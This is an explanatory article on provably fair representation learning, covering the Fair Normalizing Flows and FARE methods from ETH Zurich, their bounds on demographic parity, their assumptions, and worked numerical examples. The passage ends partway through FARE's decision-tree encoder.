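# Provably fair representation learning at ETH Zurich: Fair Normalizing Flows and FARE

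## Group fairness and the worst classifier a representation allows

Fair representation learning tries to prevent discrimination by changing data about people before anyone trains a model on it. An encoder, usually a neural network, turns each person's record into a new set of values, called a representation. The representation should keep what is useful for prediction and remove whatever reveals the person's sex, race, age group or other sensitive attribute. Most papers report how fairly a few classifiers behaved on the encoded data. A smaller number try to prove fairness guarantees for every classifier that could be trained on it.

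Martin Vechev's research group at ETH Zurich has published two methods for provably fair representation learning: Fair Normalizing Flows (FNF; Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev, 2021) and Fairness with Restricted Encoders (FARE; Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2023).

### One team encodes, many teams predict

*Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning* (Pouget, Jovanović and colleagues, 2024), a later paper from the same group, explains the setting through a company that holds a large amount of data about its users. Engineers, sales staff and marketers all want to train models on it, for purposes that nobody can list in advance. The company's leadership wants none of the resulting decisions to discriminate. It could ask every team to make its own model fair, but it would then have to audit each model separately, which soon becomes expensive. Instead, one team, the data producer,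 can encode the records once and give the other teams, the data consumers, only the representations to train on.

The arrangement moves responsibility for fairness from many parties, some of whom may not care about it, to one party whose work the leadership can check. It also applies between organisations. *Provably Fair Representations* (McNamara, Ong and Williamson, 2017) gives an example in which a credit bureau prepares the data, a bank uses it to make lending decisions, and a government authority oversees both.

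*Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes an indifferent consumer, who only wants accurate predictions, from an adversarial one, who sets out to discriminate. The producer cannot tell which kind will use the representation or what model they will use, so the guarantee has to cover all classifiers, including ones that no honest consumer would build. Any limit on how much an adversarial consumer can discriminate then applies to an indifferent one too.

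Deleting the sensitive column does not achieve this, because other columns often carry the same information. For example, neighbourhood serves as a proxy for race in redlining, where lenders refuse applicants from certain districts.

### What counts as unfair

Write $z$ for the representation, $s$ for the sensitive attribute (0 or 1) and $g$ for a downstream classifier, which gives each person a prediction of 0 or 1. A prediction of 1 is the positive one, such as approval of a loan. Demographic parity holds when both groups receive positive predictions at the same rate. The demographic parity distance measures the departure from it:

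$$\Delta_{DP}(g) = \left|P(g(z)=1 \mid s=0) - P(g(z)=1 \mid s=1)\right|.$$

If a lender approves 60% of one group and 45% of the other, the demographic parity distance is 0.15. Demographic parity does not depend on who would have repaid, so the lender can satisfy it by approving both groups at the same rate while choosing good risks in one and poor risks in the other.

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed two criteria that do take the true outcome $y$ into account. Equalized odds requires both groups to have the same rate of positive predictions among people with the same true outcome. In lending, people who would repay must have the same chance of a loan in both groups, and so must people who would default. Equal opportunity requires this only for people who would repay. A classifier that predicts every outcome correctly always meets both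 criteria, but it fails demographic parity whenever the groups repay at different rates.

(Papers differ in the details. Madras and colleagues state equal opportunity for $y=0$ instead of $y=1$, and they add the two gaps in equalized odds where Jovanović and colleagues average them, so figures from the two papers are not directly comparable.)

All three criteria compare averages over groups. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) proposed individual fairness, which requires that people who are similar for the purpose at hand receive similar treatment. Given a measure $d(x,x')$ of how far apart two people are, their chances of each outcome may differ by no more than that distance. Group parity does not imply individual fairness. For example, a lender could approve 40% of each group by picking the strongest applicants in one and drawing lots in the other. The approval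 rates would match, but a strong applicant's chance of a loan would depend on their group.

The ETH group has also certified individual fairness, in separate work from 2020. In *Learning Certified Individually Fair Representations*, by Ruoss, Balunović and colleagues, a regulator writes a rule that defines similarity. For instance, two people might count as similar if they match on every category except race and differ by at most a set amount on each numerical attribute. For a given person, the producer computes a box in the space of representations that contains everyone similar to that person. The consumer then proves that the classifier gives the same answer throughout the box. The consumer therefore has to do half of the proof, and the result holds for one person at a time. FNF and FARE require nothing from the consumer, but their guarantees cover only group averages.

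### The best guess at the group

Both methods rest on a link between unfair treatment of a group and the ability to recognise its members. Suppose someone builds a classifier $h$, called an adversary, that looks at $z$ and guesses $s$. Its balanced accuracy is the average of its accuracy on group 0 and its accuracy on group 1:

$$BA(h) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(P(h(z)=0 \mid s=0) + P(h(z)=1 \mid s=1)\right).$$

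Ordinary accuracy is misleading when one group is larger. In health records that Madras and colleagues used, where the sensitive attribute is whether a patient is over or under 70, an adversary that gives the same answer for every patient is right about 74% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as a coin toss.

Since $P(h(z)=0 \mid s=0)$ equals $1 - P(h(z)=1 \mid s=0)$, the definition rearranges to

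$$2\,BA(h) - 1 = P(h(z)=1 \mid s=1) - P(h(z)=1 \mid s=0).$$

The right-hand side is the demographic parity distance of $h$, apart from a possible minus sign. Now take any consumer's classifier $g$, perhaps one that predicts repayment, and read its output as a guess at the group. If it favours group 1, then $2\,BA(g)-1$ is exactly its demographic parity distance. If it favours group 0, reversing all its answers gives an adversary for which the same is true. Every classifier with a demographic parity distance of 0.2 therefore doubles as an adversary with a balanced accuracy of 0.6. It follows that if $h^*$ is the best adversary there is,

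$$\Delta_{DP}(g) \le 2\,BA(h^*) - 1 \quad \text{for every } g.$$

The best adversary predicts the group in which the representation $z$ is more probable. Let $p_0(z)$ and $p_1(z)$ be the probabilities of $z$ within each group (densities, if $z$ is continuous). The adversary maximises the sum of $p_1(z) - p_0(z)$ over all values of $z$ for which it predicts 1, so it should predict 1 where that difference is positive and 0 where it is negative. Where the difference is zero, either prediction gives the same sum.

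The maximum it reaches is the sum of all the positive differences. Both distributions add up to 1, so the positive and negative differences cancel, and the positive ones make up half the total absolute difference:

$$\Delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_z |p_0(z) - p_1(z)|, \qquad BA(h^*) = \frac{1+\Delta}{2}.$$

For continuous representations, an integral replaces the sum. $\Delta$ is the statistical distance, also called the total variation distance, between the distributions of the two groups' representations. It is 0 when the distributions coincide and 1 when they do not overlap. No classifier that uses only $z$ can have a demographic parity distance above $\Delta$, and this bound is tight because a consumer who uses $h^*$ as the decision rule reaches it exactly.

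A small case shows the whole calculation. Suppose the encoder outputs one of three values.

| Value of $z$ | Probability in group 0 | Probability in group 1 | Best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.2 | group 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | either |
| C | 0.2 | 0.5 | group 1 |

The absolute differences are 0.3, 0 and 0.3, and half their sum is $\Delta = 0.3$. If the adversary guesses group 1 at B, where the groups tie, it correctly classifies half of group 0 (the people at A) and 80% of group 1 (those at B or C). Its balanced accuracy is 0.65, and $2 \times 0.65 - 1 = 0.3$, which matches $\Delta$.

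Three values allow only eight yes-or-no classifiers, so one can check them all. Approving only A gives approval rates of 50% and 20%, a distance of 0.3. Approving only C, approving A and B, or approving B and C also gives 0.3. The other four give 0. One of these approves A and C but rejects B, which gives both groups an approval rate of 70%. A producer who tested only that rule would conclude that the representation was perfectly fair.

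### Where the result comes from, and how far it reaches

The ETH papers take this inequality from earlier work. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) first connected predicting a protected attribute with unequal treatment of the groups it defines. The paper uses the American "80% rule", under which a selection process raises concern if the minority's success rate is 80% or less of the majority's. It shows that any classifier that breaks the rule while selecting a fraction $\beta$ of the minority also predicts group membership with a balanced error (1 minus balanced accuracy) of at most $1/2 - \beta/8$.

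The 80% rule concerns the ratio of selection rates, not their difference, so a small $\Delta$ does not rule out a finding under the rule when few people are selected. For example, if a company hires 10% of the minority and 12.5% of the majority, it is at the 80% line, yet the demographic parity distance is only 0.025 and the corresponding adversary has a balanced accuracy of 51.25%.

McNamara and colleagues stated the bound for differences, covering any decision made from the encoded data. Madras and colleagues proved it again in terms of the statistical distance and extended it to equalized odds and equal opportunity. For those two criteria, the bound uses the distances between the groups' representations among people with the same true outcome, which can be large even when the overall $\Delta$ is small. For example, a representation might have two values, each covering half of either group,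 where the people who would repay are those at the first value in group 0 and those at the second value in group 1. The overall $\Delta$ is 0, but a lender who approves everyone at the first value accepts every good borrower in group 0 and none in group 1. Because a bound on equalized odds requires labels, it holds only for the outcome those labels record, whereas a bound on demographic parity needs no labels and holds for any task.

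### Why training against an adversary is not enough

Before FNF, the usual way to learn fair representations was adversarial training, which *Censoring Representations with an Adversary* (Edwards and Storkey, 2015) applied to the problem. Training alternates between two neural networks, an adversary that learns to predict the sensitive attribute from $z$ and an encoder that learns to make that prediction harder. A third network usually checks that $z$ still predicts some useful label. If the adversary's accuracy ends up near chance, the encoder appears to have removed the sensitive information.

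Madras and colleagues changed the adversary's training score to match the quantity in the inequality. Earlier versions used cross-entropy, a standard loss for classifiers, which can train the adversary toward the wrong goal when the groups differ in size. The new score first averages the adversary's errors within each group. The score of an optimal adversary then bounds the demographic parity distance of every downstream classifier.

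The trouble lies in the word "optimal". The trained adversary is one particular $h$, and for any particular $h$ the derivation above gives

$$2\,BA(h) - 1 \le 2\,BA(h^*) - 1 = \Delta.$$

The adversary's score is a lower bound on $\Delta$, meaning that some classifier can be at least this unfair. The producer needs an upper bound that holds for every classifier. A lower score does not prove that the encoder reduced $\Delta$, because the encoder may only have moved the information to where this adversary does not detect it.

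In the A, B, C example, suppose the adversary comes from a family that can only test whether a record is B. Both groups have B with probability 0.3, so its balanced accuracy is exactly 0.5 and its score is 0. Training would stop there because the adversary can detect nothing left to remove, yet a consumer who can tell A from C reaches a score of 0.3.

The adversary can fall short of $h^*$ in two ways. Its family of models may not contain $h^*$, as here, and Edwards and Storkey's bound covers only classifiers in that family. Training may also fail to find the best model in the family, because the optimisation problem is not convex and gradient steps can settle on a worse one. Edwards and Storkey say it is unrealistic to expect a global optimum and call their procedure a heuristic.

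A larger adversary narrows the gap without closing it, and the training run doesn't show how much of it remains. McNamara and colleagues raised this objection in 2017, noting that such tests show only that one particular learner failed to be unfair. They added that a party who wants a representation to look fair has a reason to test it with a weak learner. *Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking* (2022), which proposes an improved form of adversarial training, acknowledges that a strong opponent may still recover bias after training against a weak one. Later experiments, including those in the FNF paper, showed that this happens in practice.

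Because the form of $h^*$ is known, it can be written down directly, without training, if $p_0(z)$ and $p_1(z)$ can be computed. With an ordinary neural network as the encoder, many different records can map to the same $z$, and there is no practical way to find them all and add up their probabilities. Both ETH methods address this by restricting the encoder. In FNF, the encoder for each group is invertible, so exactly one record in that group maps to a given $z$, and its probability determines that of $z$. In FARE, the encoder has finitely many possible outputs, and the producer can count how often records from each group map to each one.

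## Fair Normalizing Flows: a guarantee that depends on knowing the distribution

Balunović and colleagues explain the idea behind FNF with an artificial population in which each record is a point on a plane. Group 0 forms two clusters in the upper half, centred at (−3, 3) and (3, 3). Group 1 forms two in the lower half, centred at (−3, −3) and (3, −3). The label to predict is 1 when a point's two coordinates have the same sign. The vertical coordinate reveals the group almost every time, but a classifier needs it to predict the label, which depends on both signs.

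Multiplying both coordinates by −1 only for group 1 solves the problem. The cluster at (−3, −3) moves to (3, 3) and the one at (3, −3) moves to (−3, 3), so the two groups now have the same distribution and $\Delta$ is 0. The label can still be predicted, since in both groups it is now 1 for points on the right and 0 for points on the left. The researchers also trained encoders against an adversary on this population, 100 times from different random starting points. The recovery rate was unstable and rarely fell to the 50% expected of a fair representation, whereas FNF reliably reached 50%.

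### One invertible encoder per group

FNF learns such transformations from data. It has two encoders, $f_0$ for group 0 and $f_1$ for group 1. Each is a normalizing flow, an invertible neural network whose output density can be computed exactly from its input density. For most of the continuous data, the encoders use RealNVP, which stacks layers that each leave some features unchanged and use them to compute how much to scale and shift the others. The unchanged features remain in the output, so one can recompute the scaling and shift and undo them.

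Let $p_a(x)$ be the density of records in group $a$. The density at $z$ is that of the one record in the group that maps there, corrected for how much the encoder stretches the space around it:

$$\log p_{Z_a}(z) = \log p_a\left(f_a^{-1}(z)\right) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f_a^{-1}(z)}{\partial z}\right|.$$

This is the change-of-variables formula, and its determinant measures the change in volume. If there is one feature and the encoder doubles it, the records spread over twice the length and the density halves. In RealNVP the determinant follows directly from the stretch factors, so it takes little computation.

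A producer who knows both densities can write down the optimal adversary $\mu^*$, which predicts group 1 wherever $p_{Z_0}(z) \le p_{Z_1}(z)$. The producer draws records from each group, encodes them and counts how often $\mu^*$ predicts group 1. The difference between the two groups' rates estimates $\Delta$, so the producer doesn't need to train an adversary.

Training the encoders calls for a smoother quantity. Since $\mu^*$ only answers 0 or 1, a tiny change in an encoder's weights usually changes none of its answers, so gradient descent has nothing to follow. FNF instead minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two encoded distributions. This is the average, over records from one group, of how much more probable they are under their own group's density than under the other's, on a logarithmic scale. FNF adds up both directions. For a batch of $B$ records from each group,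 the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_0 = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B}\left(\log p_{Z_0}(z_0^j) - \log p_{Z_1}(z_0^j)\right), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \gamma(\mathcal{L}_0 + \mathcal{L}_1) + (1-\gamma)\,\mathcal{L}_{clf},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_1$ is the same expression with the groups exchanged. $\mathcal{L}_{clf}$ is the loss of a classifier that learns to predict some useful label from $z$ at the same time. At $\gamma = 0$ the encoders serve only that classifier, and at $\gamma = 1$ only fairness.

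Lemma 5.3 of the paper justifies the substitution:

$$\Delta^2 \le \tfrac{1}{4}\left(KL(p_{Z_0}, p_{Z_1}) + KL(p_{Z_1}, p_{Z_0})\right).$$

Pinsker's inequality bounds $\Delta^2$ by half the divergence in either direction, and averaging the two bounds gives the lemma. Pushing the divergence towards 0 therefore pushes $\Delta$ towards 0 as well. In the A, B, C example from the previous section, each divergence is about 0.27, so the lemma bounds $\Delta$ by 0.37. The actual value of $\Delta$ is 0.3. After training, the producer stops using the divergence and computes $\Delta$ with $\mu^*$.

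Because both encoders are invertible, every record has a counterpart in the other group that maps to the same $z$. Balunović and colleagues looked at these pairs in data on American communities, grouped by whether they had more or fewer white residents. At $\gamma = 0$, one cluster of communities had an average log-density of −4.3, while their counterparts averaged −130.1, which means that communities like the counterparts practically never occur. Anyone who saw those values of $z$ would therefore know the group. At $\gamma = 1$, the averages were nearly equal, at −2.8 and −3.0.

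### Matching categories by rank

When every feature is categorical, an invertible encoder can only permute the possible records. Lemma 5.4 gives the permutation with the smallest $\Delta$. The producer sorts the possible records once by their probability in group 0 and once by their probability in group 1, then pairs records with the same rank.

In the example, A, B and C have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in group 0, and 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 in group 1. From least to most probable, the order is C, B, A in group 0 and A, B, C in group 1, so the encoder leaves group 0 unchanged and swaps A with C in group 1. Both groups now have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and $\Delta$ falls from 0.3 to 0. $\Delta$ does not always reach 0, because swapping rearranges the probabilities without changing their values. If group 1's probabilities had been 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the lowest possible $\Delta$ would have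 been 0.1.

Matching by rank doesn't account for what the records mean. Suppose A stands for a high income, B for a middle one and C for a low one. After the swap, a lender who approves everyone with $z = A$ approves the high earners of group 0 and the low earners of group 1. The approval rates are equal, but the representation has lost most of its use for predicting repayment.

Balunović and colleagues therefore add a second mapping, which splits the records by the label a classifier predicts and then matches ranks within each part. If the classifier predicts repayment for A and B, group 1 swaps A with B and leaves C in place. Predicted repayers are now paired only with predicted repayers, but $\Delta$ is still 0.3 because predicted repayers make up 80% of group 0 and 50% of group 1. The producer picks between the two mappings at random, with odds set by $\gamma$. With even odds and a fresh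 choice for each person, $\Delta$ in the example is 0.15.

### The encoder has to know each person's group

To swap A with C in group 1 only, the producer must know who is in group 1. It therefore needs the sensitive attribute for training and for every new person whose record a consumer wants to score. A single invertible encoder for everyone would not need the attribute, but it would only rename the records, leaving the groups as easy to tell apart as before.

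Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2022) took that route at about the same time in *Fair Group-Shared Representations with Normalizing Flows*. They assume that the group is unknown in use, so they send every record through one flow trained on the whole population and then backwards through another trained on a single group. They acknowledge that a bijection cannot remove information about the attribute. In their tests, simple classifiers became worse at recovering it, but their method provides no bound.

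Because FNF uses the attribute, it also gives two people with identical records different representations if their groups differ. In the example, someone with record A keeps the value A in group 0 and gets C in group 1. Laws against direct discrimination often forbid treating people differently because of such an attribute, and privacy law may restrict collecting it. Balunović and colleagues do not discuss whether a producer could lawfully use FNF.

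*Simple and Effective Specialized Representations for Fair Classifiers* (2025), which proposes a rival method, criticizes FNF for needing the attribute and for the computation required to train a separate flow for each group. At the scale of the FNF experiments, that computation was modest. The slowest training run, on health records, made 80 passes over the data at about 30 seconds each, on a desktop computer with one graphics card.

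### What exactly FNF guarantees

The producer estimates $\Delta$ from a finite number of draws, so the estimate $\hat\Delta$ may be too low. By Lemma 5.2, $\Delta \le \hat\Delta + \epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ if the number of draws from each group is

$$n \ge \frac{2}{\epsilon^2}\,\log\frac{2}{1-\sqrt{1-\delta}}.$$

The lemma follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of many bounded draws can be from its expected value. For 95% confidence, the producer needs about 3,500 draws per group for a margin of 0.05, and 25 times as many for a margin of 0.01.

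If $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the true densities, then with the stated confidence, no classifier that uses only $z$ has a demographic parity distance above $\hat\Delta + \epsilon$. "Fair Normalizing Flows" says that the same number also bounds equalized odds, but to get that bound the producer has to repeat the calculation among people with the same true outcome, as the lending example in the previous section showed.

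A producer normally has only estimates of the densities, fitted to data. Theorem 5.5 covers this case. If each estimate is within $\eta/2$ of the truth in total variation distance, the true $\Delta$ is at most $\eta$ larger than the one for the estimated densities. An invertible encoder preserves the total variation distance between two distributions, so an error in the estimate passes through it unchanged. Putting the two results together gives

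$$\Delta \le \hat\Delta + \epsilon + \eta.$$

(The paper's proofs sometimes leave out the factor of one half in the total variation distance, which does not affect the results.)

The producer can make $\epsilon$ as small as it likes by drawing more records from the estimated density, which takes only computing time, but this does not reduce $\eta$. Suppose the producer believes that group 1's probabilities for A, B and C are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, but they are actually 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. After swapping A with C, it computes a $\Delta$ of 0, and drawing a million records from its estimate will give the same result. Group 1's real probabilities after the swap are 0.4 for A and 0.3 for C, and the true $\Delta$ is 0.1.

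If the densities are wrong, the $\mu^*$ built from them is just one particular adversary, so testing it on real records gives only a lower bound on $\Delta$.

Balunović and colleagues write that the constants in Theorem 5.5 are often intractable to compute, and they report no value for $\eta$ in their experiments. They therefore prove their guarantee for the estimated population, and whether it also holds for the real one is an empirical question. In *Encoding Sensitive Data with Guarantees*, a blog post about the method, Balunović (2022) likewise says that the guarantees assume known input distributions, which one mostly has to approximate in practice.

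### Results on five data sets

The experiments used five standard data sets. Adult and Compas had only categorical features after preprocessing, so the researchers encoded them by rank matching and used RealNVP encoders for the other three. The last column gives the accuracy of an ordinary classifier before and after the researchers dropped features to make the densities easier to estimate.

| Data | Prediction task | Sensitive attribute | Density estimate | Accuracy before and after dropping features |
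|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Income above $50,000 | Sex | Neural network (MADE) | 85.0%, 84.4% |
| Compas | Reoffending within two years | Race | Neural network (MADE) | 65.3%, 65.0% |
| Crime | Violent crime above the median | Race | Mixture of Gaussians | 85.5%, 85.2% |
| Health | Index of serious illness | Age over 60 | Normalizing flow (RealNVP) | 80.1%, 76.1% |
| Law School | Admission | Race | Mixture of Gaussians | 88.2%, 86.4% |

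On all five datasets, raising $\gamma$ lowered both $\Delta$ and accuracy, and accuracy fell most where the label and the attribute were closely related. On Health, FNF reduced a classifier's demographic parity distance from 0.39 to 0.08 and its accuracy by 3.9 percentage points. The 0.08 applies only to that classifier, and the worst case can be much higher. An FNF encoder trained on a variant of the same data had a $\Delta$ of 0.31.

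On the Adult dataset, Balunović and colleagues compared FNF with three methods that train against an adversary: LAFTR (by Madras and colleagues), MaxEnt-ARL and Adversarial Forgetting. They attacked each representation first with adversaries from the family used in training and then with adversaries from outside it. LAFTR had trained against an adversary with one hidden layer of 8 neurons, and they attacked it with one that had three layers of 200. For the other two, they needed only some simple preprocessing of the representation.

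| Method | Accuracy on income | Adversary from the training family | Adversary from outside it | Computed bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Forgetting | 85.99% | 66.68% | 74.50% | none |
| MaxEnt-ARL | 85.90% | 50.00% | 85.18% | none |
| LAFTR | 86.09% | 72.05% | 84.58% | none |
| FNF | 84.43% | not applicable | 59.56% | 61.12% |

In the most extreme case, MaxEnt-ARL's own adversary did no better than chance, so a producer would have thought the representation perfectly fair, but another adversary recovered a person's sex 85% of the time. FNF lost about one and a half points of accuracy on the income task and leaked far less. Its bound of 61.12% corresponds to a $\Delta$ of 0.22. The comparison covers only one setting of each rival method, so it does not show how they would perform if tuned harder for fairness.

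Invertibility also lets the producer translate a decision back into the original features. For applicants rejected by a classifier on the Law School data, the researchers found the nearest accepted point in the representation space and decoded the difference. To be accepted, non-white applicants would on average have needed 4.2 more points on the LSAT admission test and a grade average 0.7 higher. White applicants would have needed 7.7 more points and a grade average 0.6 higher.

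*Efficient Fairness-Performance Pareto Front Computation* (Kozdoba, Perets and Mannor, 2024) approximates the highest accuracy that any representation allows at a given $\Delta$, without training a representation. On Health, Crime and Law School, FNF was less accurate than this estimated optimum and had difficulty covering the full range of $\Delta$.

Kozdoba and colleagues proved that any representation of finitely many records can be replaced by one that is equally fair and at least as accurate, in which each $z$ comes from at most one record per group. Invertibility itself is therefore not the problem, although their replacement may split a record at random among several values of $z$, which a flow cannot do.

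### How good were the density estimates?

Balunović and colleagues tested their density estimates indirectly. For each FNF model, they trained a neural network with two hidden layers of 50 neurons to recover the attribute from encoded real data. They compared its accuracy with the bound computed from the estimated densities, $(1+\hat\Delta)/2$. The networks' accuracy came close to the bound but did not exceed it, so the researchers concluded that the estimates were good enough in practice.

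Passing this test is some evidence for the estimated bound, since a network that beat the bound would have proved the estimate wrong. But the paper finds this kind of test insufficient in other people's work. On Adult, the assessment of MaxEnt-ARL changed completely with a different adversary. A better adversary might likewise exploit a difference between the real groups that the density estimates missed.

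Estimation was also easier than it would be in many applications, because the researchers kept only 6 of the 128 attributes in Crime and three features in Law School. They describe the loss of accuracy from dropping features as slight, which is reasonable for three of the data sets, but on Health it was four points. FNF probably loses a further 3.9 points there, since its encoders start from the reduced data.

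The Health dataset raises a further doubt because RealNVP models continuous values, but several of the dataset's remaining features, such as medical specialty and number of claims, are categories or counts. Cerrato and colleagues, who also used RealNVP, say it is unclear in theory how such a model treats discrete features.

### The argument over density estimation

In response to concerns about density estimates, the FNF paper notes that the data relevant to fairness often have few dimensions and that there are proofs of accuracy for some families of estimators. It cites results for mixtures of Gaussians and for kernel density estimation, which places a small bump on each observed record and adds the bumps up. FNF also works with any differentiable density estimate and will benefit from better ones. On the Crime dataset, three estimators led to similar trade-offs between accuracy and $\Delta$.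 This shows that the method is stable, but each value of $\Delta$ was computed from the corresponding density estimate, so their agreement does not show how far any of them was from the true value.

The proof for Gaussian mixtures concerns mixtures of two Gaussians, but the researchers fitted eight to each group in the Law School dataset. No proof of this kind helps if the population is not a mixture of Gaussians.

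In their ethics statement, Balunović and colleagues propose that data regulators set up a framework for density estimation and that industrial partners do the estimation. This would make clear who is responsible for the estimate, and an independent party would have less reason than the producer to choose a flattering one. It would not make the estimate more accurate, though, and Balunović and colleagues warn that the harm poor estimates could do is still largely unexplored.

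Kozdoba and colleagues call the assumption of known densities "quite significant", because this information is usually missing and hard to obtain from data. Jovanović and colleagues, two of whom (Balunović and Vechev) also co-wrote the FNF paper, make the sharpest objection in FARE. They require a certificate to hold without assumptions about the population, and argue that FNF fails this test because densities can be estimated with high confidence only under restrictive conditions, such as a limit on how sharply the density can change between similar records.

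Without such a limit, any finite sample of continuous data could have come from a density with narrow spikes between the observed points, and an adversary who knew where the spikes were could use them to tell the groups apart. No one can verify from the sample alone that the limit holds. Both papers cite Heinrich Jiang's 2017 study of kernel density estimation, the FNF paper as evidence that good estimates are provably possible and the FARE paper as an example of the assumptions such estimates need.

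*Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a more recent method that does not need densities. The user chooses the largest acceptable demographic parity distance and the confidence level. The method trains an adversary on one part of the data, tests it on another, and releases the representation only if a statistical upper bound on the adversary's success is low enough. The proof assumes that this adversary is optimal, but in practice it is a trained network, so a stronger adversary that nobody has tried could again break the guarantee.

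## FARE: a certificate computed from a finite sample

Jovanović and colleagues designed FARE to avoid the density estimates that FNF's guarantee depends on. The producer counts how many members of each group the encoder maps to each of its possible outputs, called cells, then uses standard confidence intervals to account for sampling error.

### Five requirements for a practical certificate

The researchers first set out what a certificate would have to achieve to be of use to a data producer. It is a number $T^*$, computed from a data set $D$ of $n$ records, such that

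$$\sup_{g} \Delta_{DP}(g) \le T^*(n, D)$$

with probability at least $1-\epsilon$ over the random draw of the records. (Here $\epsilon$ is a probability of error, not a margin as in FNF.) They break the definition into five requirements:

- The bound holds with high probability for the data set the producer actually collected. A bound on the average over all possible data sets gives no assurance about any one of them.
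- It holds for a finite sample. Madras and colleagues' bound falls short here because they only approximate the optimal adversary.
- It needs no assumption about the distribution of the data. FNF does not meet this requirement.
- It needs no assumption about the downstream classifier.
- The producer can compute it on real data, and it comes out below 1.

The more recent *Simple and Effective Specialized Representations for Fair Classifiers* does not meet the fourth requirement, because its guarantee covers only logistic classifiers. The sensitive attribute may stay in the representation as long as no logistic classifier can extract it, so a consumer who trains a decision tree instead has no guarantee.

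The fifth requirement is easy to meet. Demographic parity distance cannot exceed 1, so a certificate of 0.9 would meet the requirement but be of little use to a lender.

### Counting instead of modelling

A restricted encoder has $k$ possible outputs, $z_1, \dots, z_k$. The balanced accuracy of the best adversary is then a finite sum, which Bayes' rule turns into a sum of proportions:

$$BA(h^*) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\max\left(p_0(z_i), p_1(z_i)\right) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} p(z_i)\,\max\left(\frac{q_i(0)}{2q(0)}, \frac{q_i(1)}{2q(1)}\right).$$

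Here $p(z_i)$ is the share of all people who are in cell $i$, $q_i(s)$ is the share of that cell's members who belong to group $s$, and $q(s)$ is group $s$'s share of the population.

In the A, B, C example, suppose the two groups are equally large. Both denominators are 1, so the maximum is the larger group's share of the cell. Cell A holds 35% of all people, and 71.4% of them belong to group 0. Cell B holds 30%, split evenly between the groups. Cell C holds 35%, and 71.4% of them belong to group 1. The sum is $0.35 \times 0.714 + 0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.35 \times 0.714 = 0.65$, which equals the balanced accuracy found earlier.

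A producer who has only a sample replaces each unknown proportion with a cautious bound. FARE does this in three steps, each of which uses a separate part of the data and accounts for part of the 5% total error.

FARE uses the training set to bound the groups' shares of the population, $q(0)$ and $q(1)$, with an error probability $\epsilon_b$ of 0.5%. The bounds are Clopper–Pearson intervals, which are valid for any sample size. The lower limit is the smallest share that would still give a count at least as high as the observed one with more than a set small probability. The bounds remain valid even though the producer also trained the encoder on these records, because the encoder does not affect who belongs to which group.

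The producer uses the validation set to compute a bound $t_i$ on the maximum for each cell. For each group, the producer takes the upper limit of a Clopper–Pearson interval for the group's share of the cell and divides it by twice the lower bound on the group's population share. The larger result is $t_i$. The error probability $\epsilon_c$ for this step is 4%, divided equally among the cells, so by the union bound the chance that at least one interval fails is at most 4%. This step needs records that were not used to train the encoder, because training favours cells that look balanced in the training data, and that balance is partly due to chance.

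The test set shows how common each cell is. The producer looks up $t_i$ for every test record, averages the values and adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality:

$$S^* = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} t_{\text{cell}(j)} + (b-a)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\epsilon_s)}{2n}}.$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the smallest and largest of the $t_i$, and $\epsilon_s$ is 0.5%. The inequality requires the $t_i$ to be fixed in advance, which is why a third data set is needed. The result $S^*$ bounds the best adversary's balanced accuracy, and the certificate is $T^* = 2S^* - 1$.

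The next table works through the example, using the normal approximation to the Clopper–Pearson intervals and samples whose proportions match the population's exactly.

| Quantity | True value | Bound with 10,000 people per split | Bound with 100,000 per split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells A and C | 0.714 | 0.754 | 0.727 |
| Cell B | 0.500 | 0.538 | 0.512 |
| Balanced accuracy of the best adversary | 0.650 | 0.693 | 0.663 |
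| Demographic parity distance | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.33 |

With 10,000 people per split, the certificate is 0.09 too high. Uncertainty about the population shares and uncertainty about the cells each account for about 0.04 of this, and the Hoeffding margin for less than 0.01. Ten times as much data shrinks the excess by a factor of about three, the square root of ten.

Suppose the encoder now merges A and C into one cell. Both groups have 70% of their members in the merged cell and 30% in B, so the true $\Delta$ is 0. With 10,000 people per split, $T^*$ is about 0.06. It can't reach 0, because a finite sample can't prove that a cell is exactly balanced. Merging lowers the certificate, but consumers can no longer tell A from C. If A stands for a high income and C for a low one, a lender learns only whether an applicant's income is in the middle.

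For equalized odds, the producer repeats the same steps separately for people with each true outcome, using half the allowed error for each. With more than two groups, the producer certifies every pair of groups and divides the allowed error among the pairs.

### A decision tree that balances the groups

The procedure certifies any encoder with finitely many outputs, but the certificate is poor if the cells are badly chosen. When Jovanović and colleagues grouped records with k-means, a standard clustering method that ignores fairness, both the measured unfairness and the certificates were much worse than with their own encoder.

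That encoder is a decision tree. It splits the records on one feature at a time, and each leaf becomes a cell. A leaf's representation consists of the median of each continuous feature and the most common value of each categorical feature among its training records. In one six-leaf tree trained on US census data, one cell contained everyone over 24 with at least a bachelor's degree and a job in management, business or science. Unlike FNF's encoder, the tree takes only the features $x$ as input, so the producer needs to know people's groups for training and certification but not for encoding new people.

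An ordinary classification tree chooses splits that make the label $y$ as uniform as possible within each leaf. It measures this by Gini impurity, $Gini_y = 2p_y(1-p_y)$, where $p_y$ is the share of positive labels. The impurity is 0 when all labels agree and 0.5 when they are evenly divided. FARE adds a second term for the sensitive attribute:

$$FairGini = (1-\gamma)\,Gini_y + \gamma\,(0.5 - Gini_s).$$

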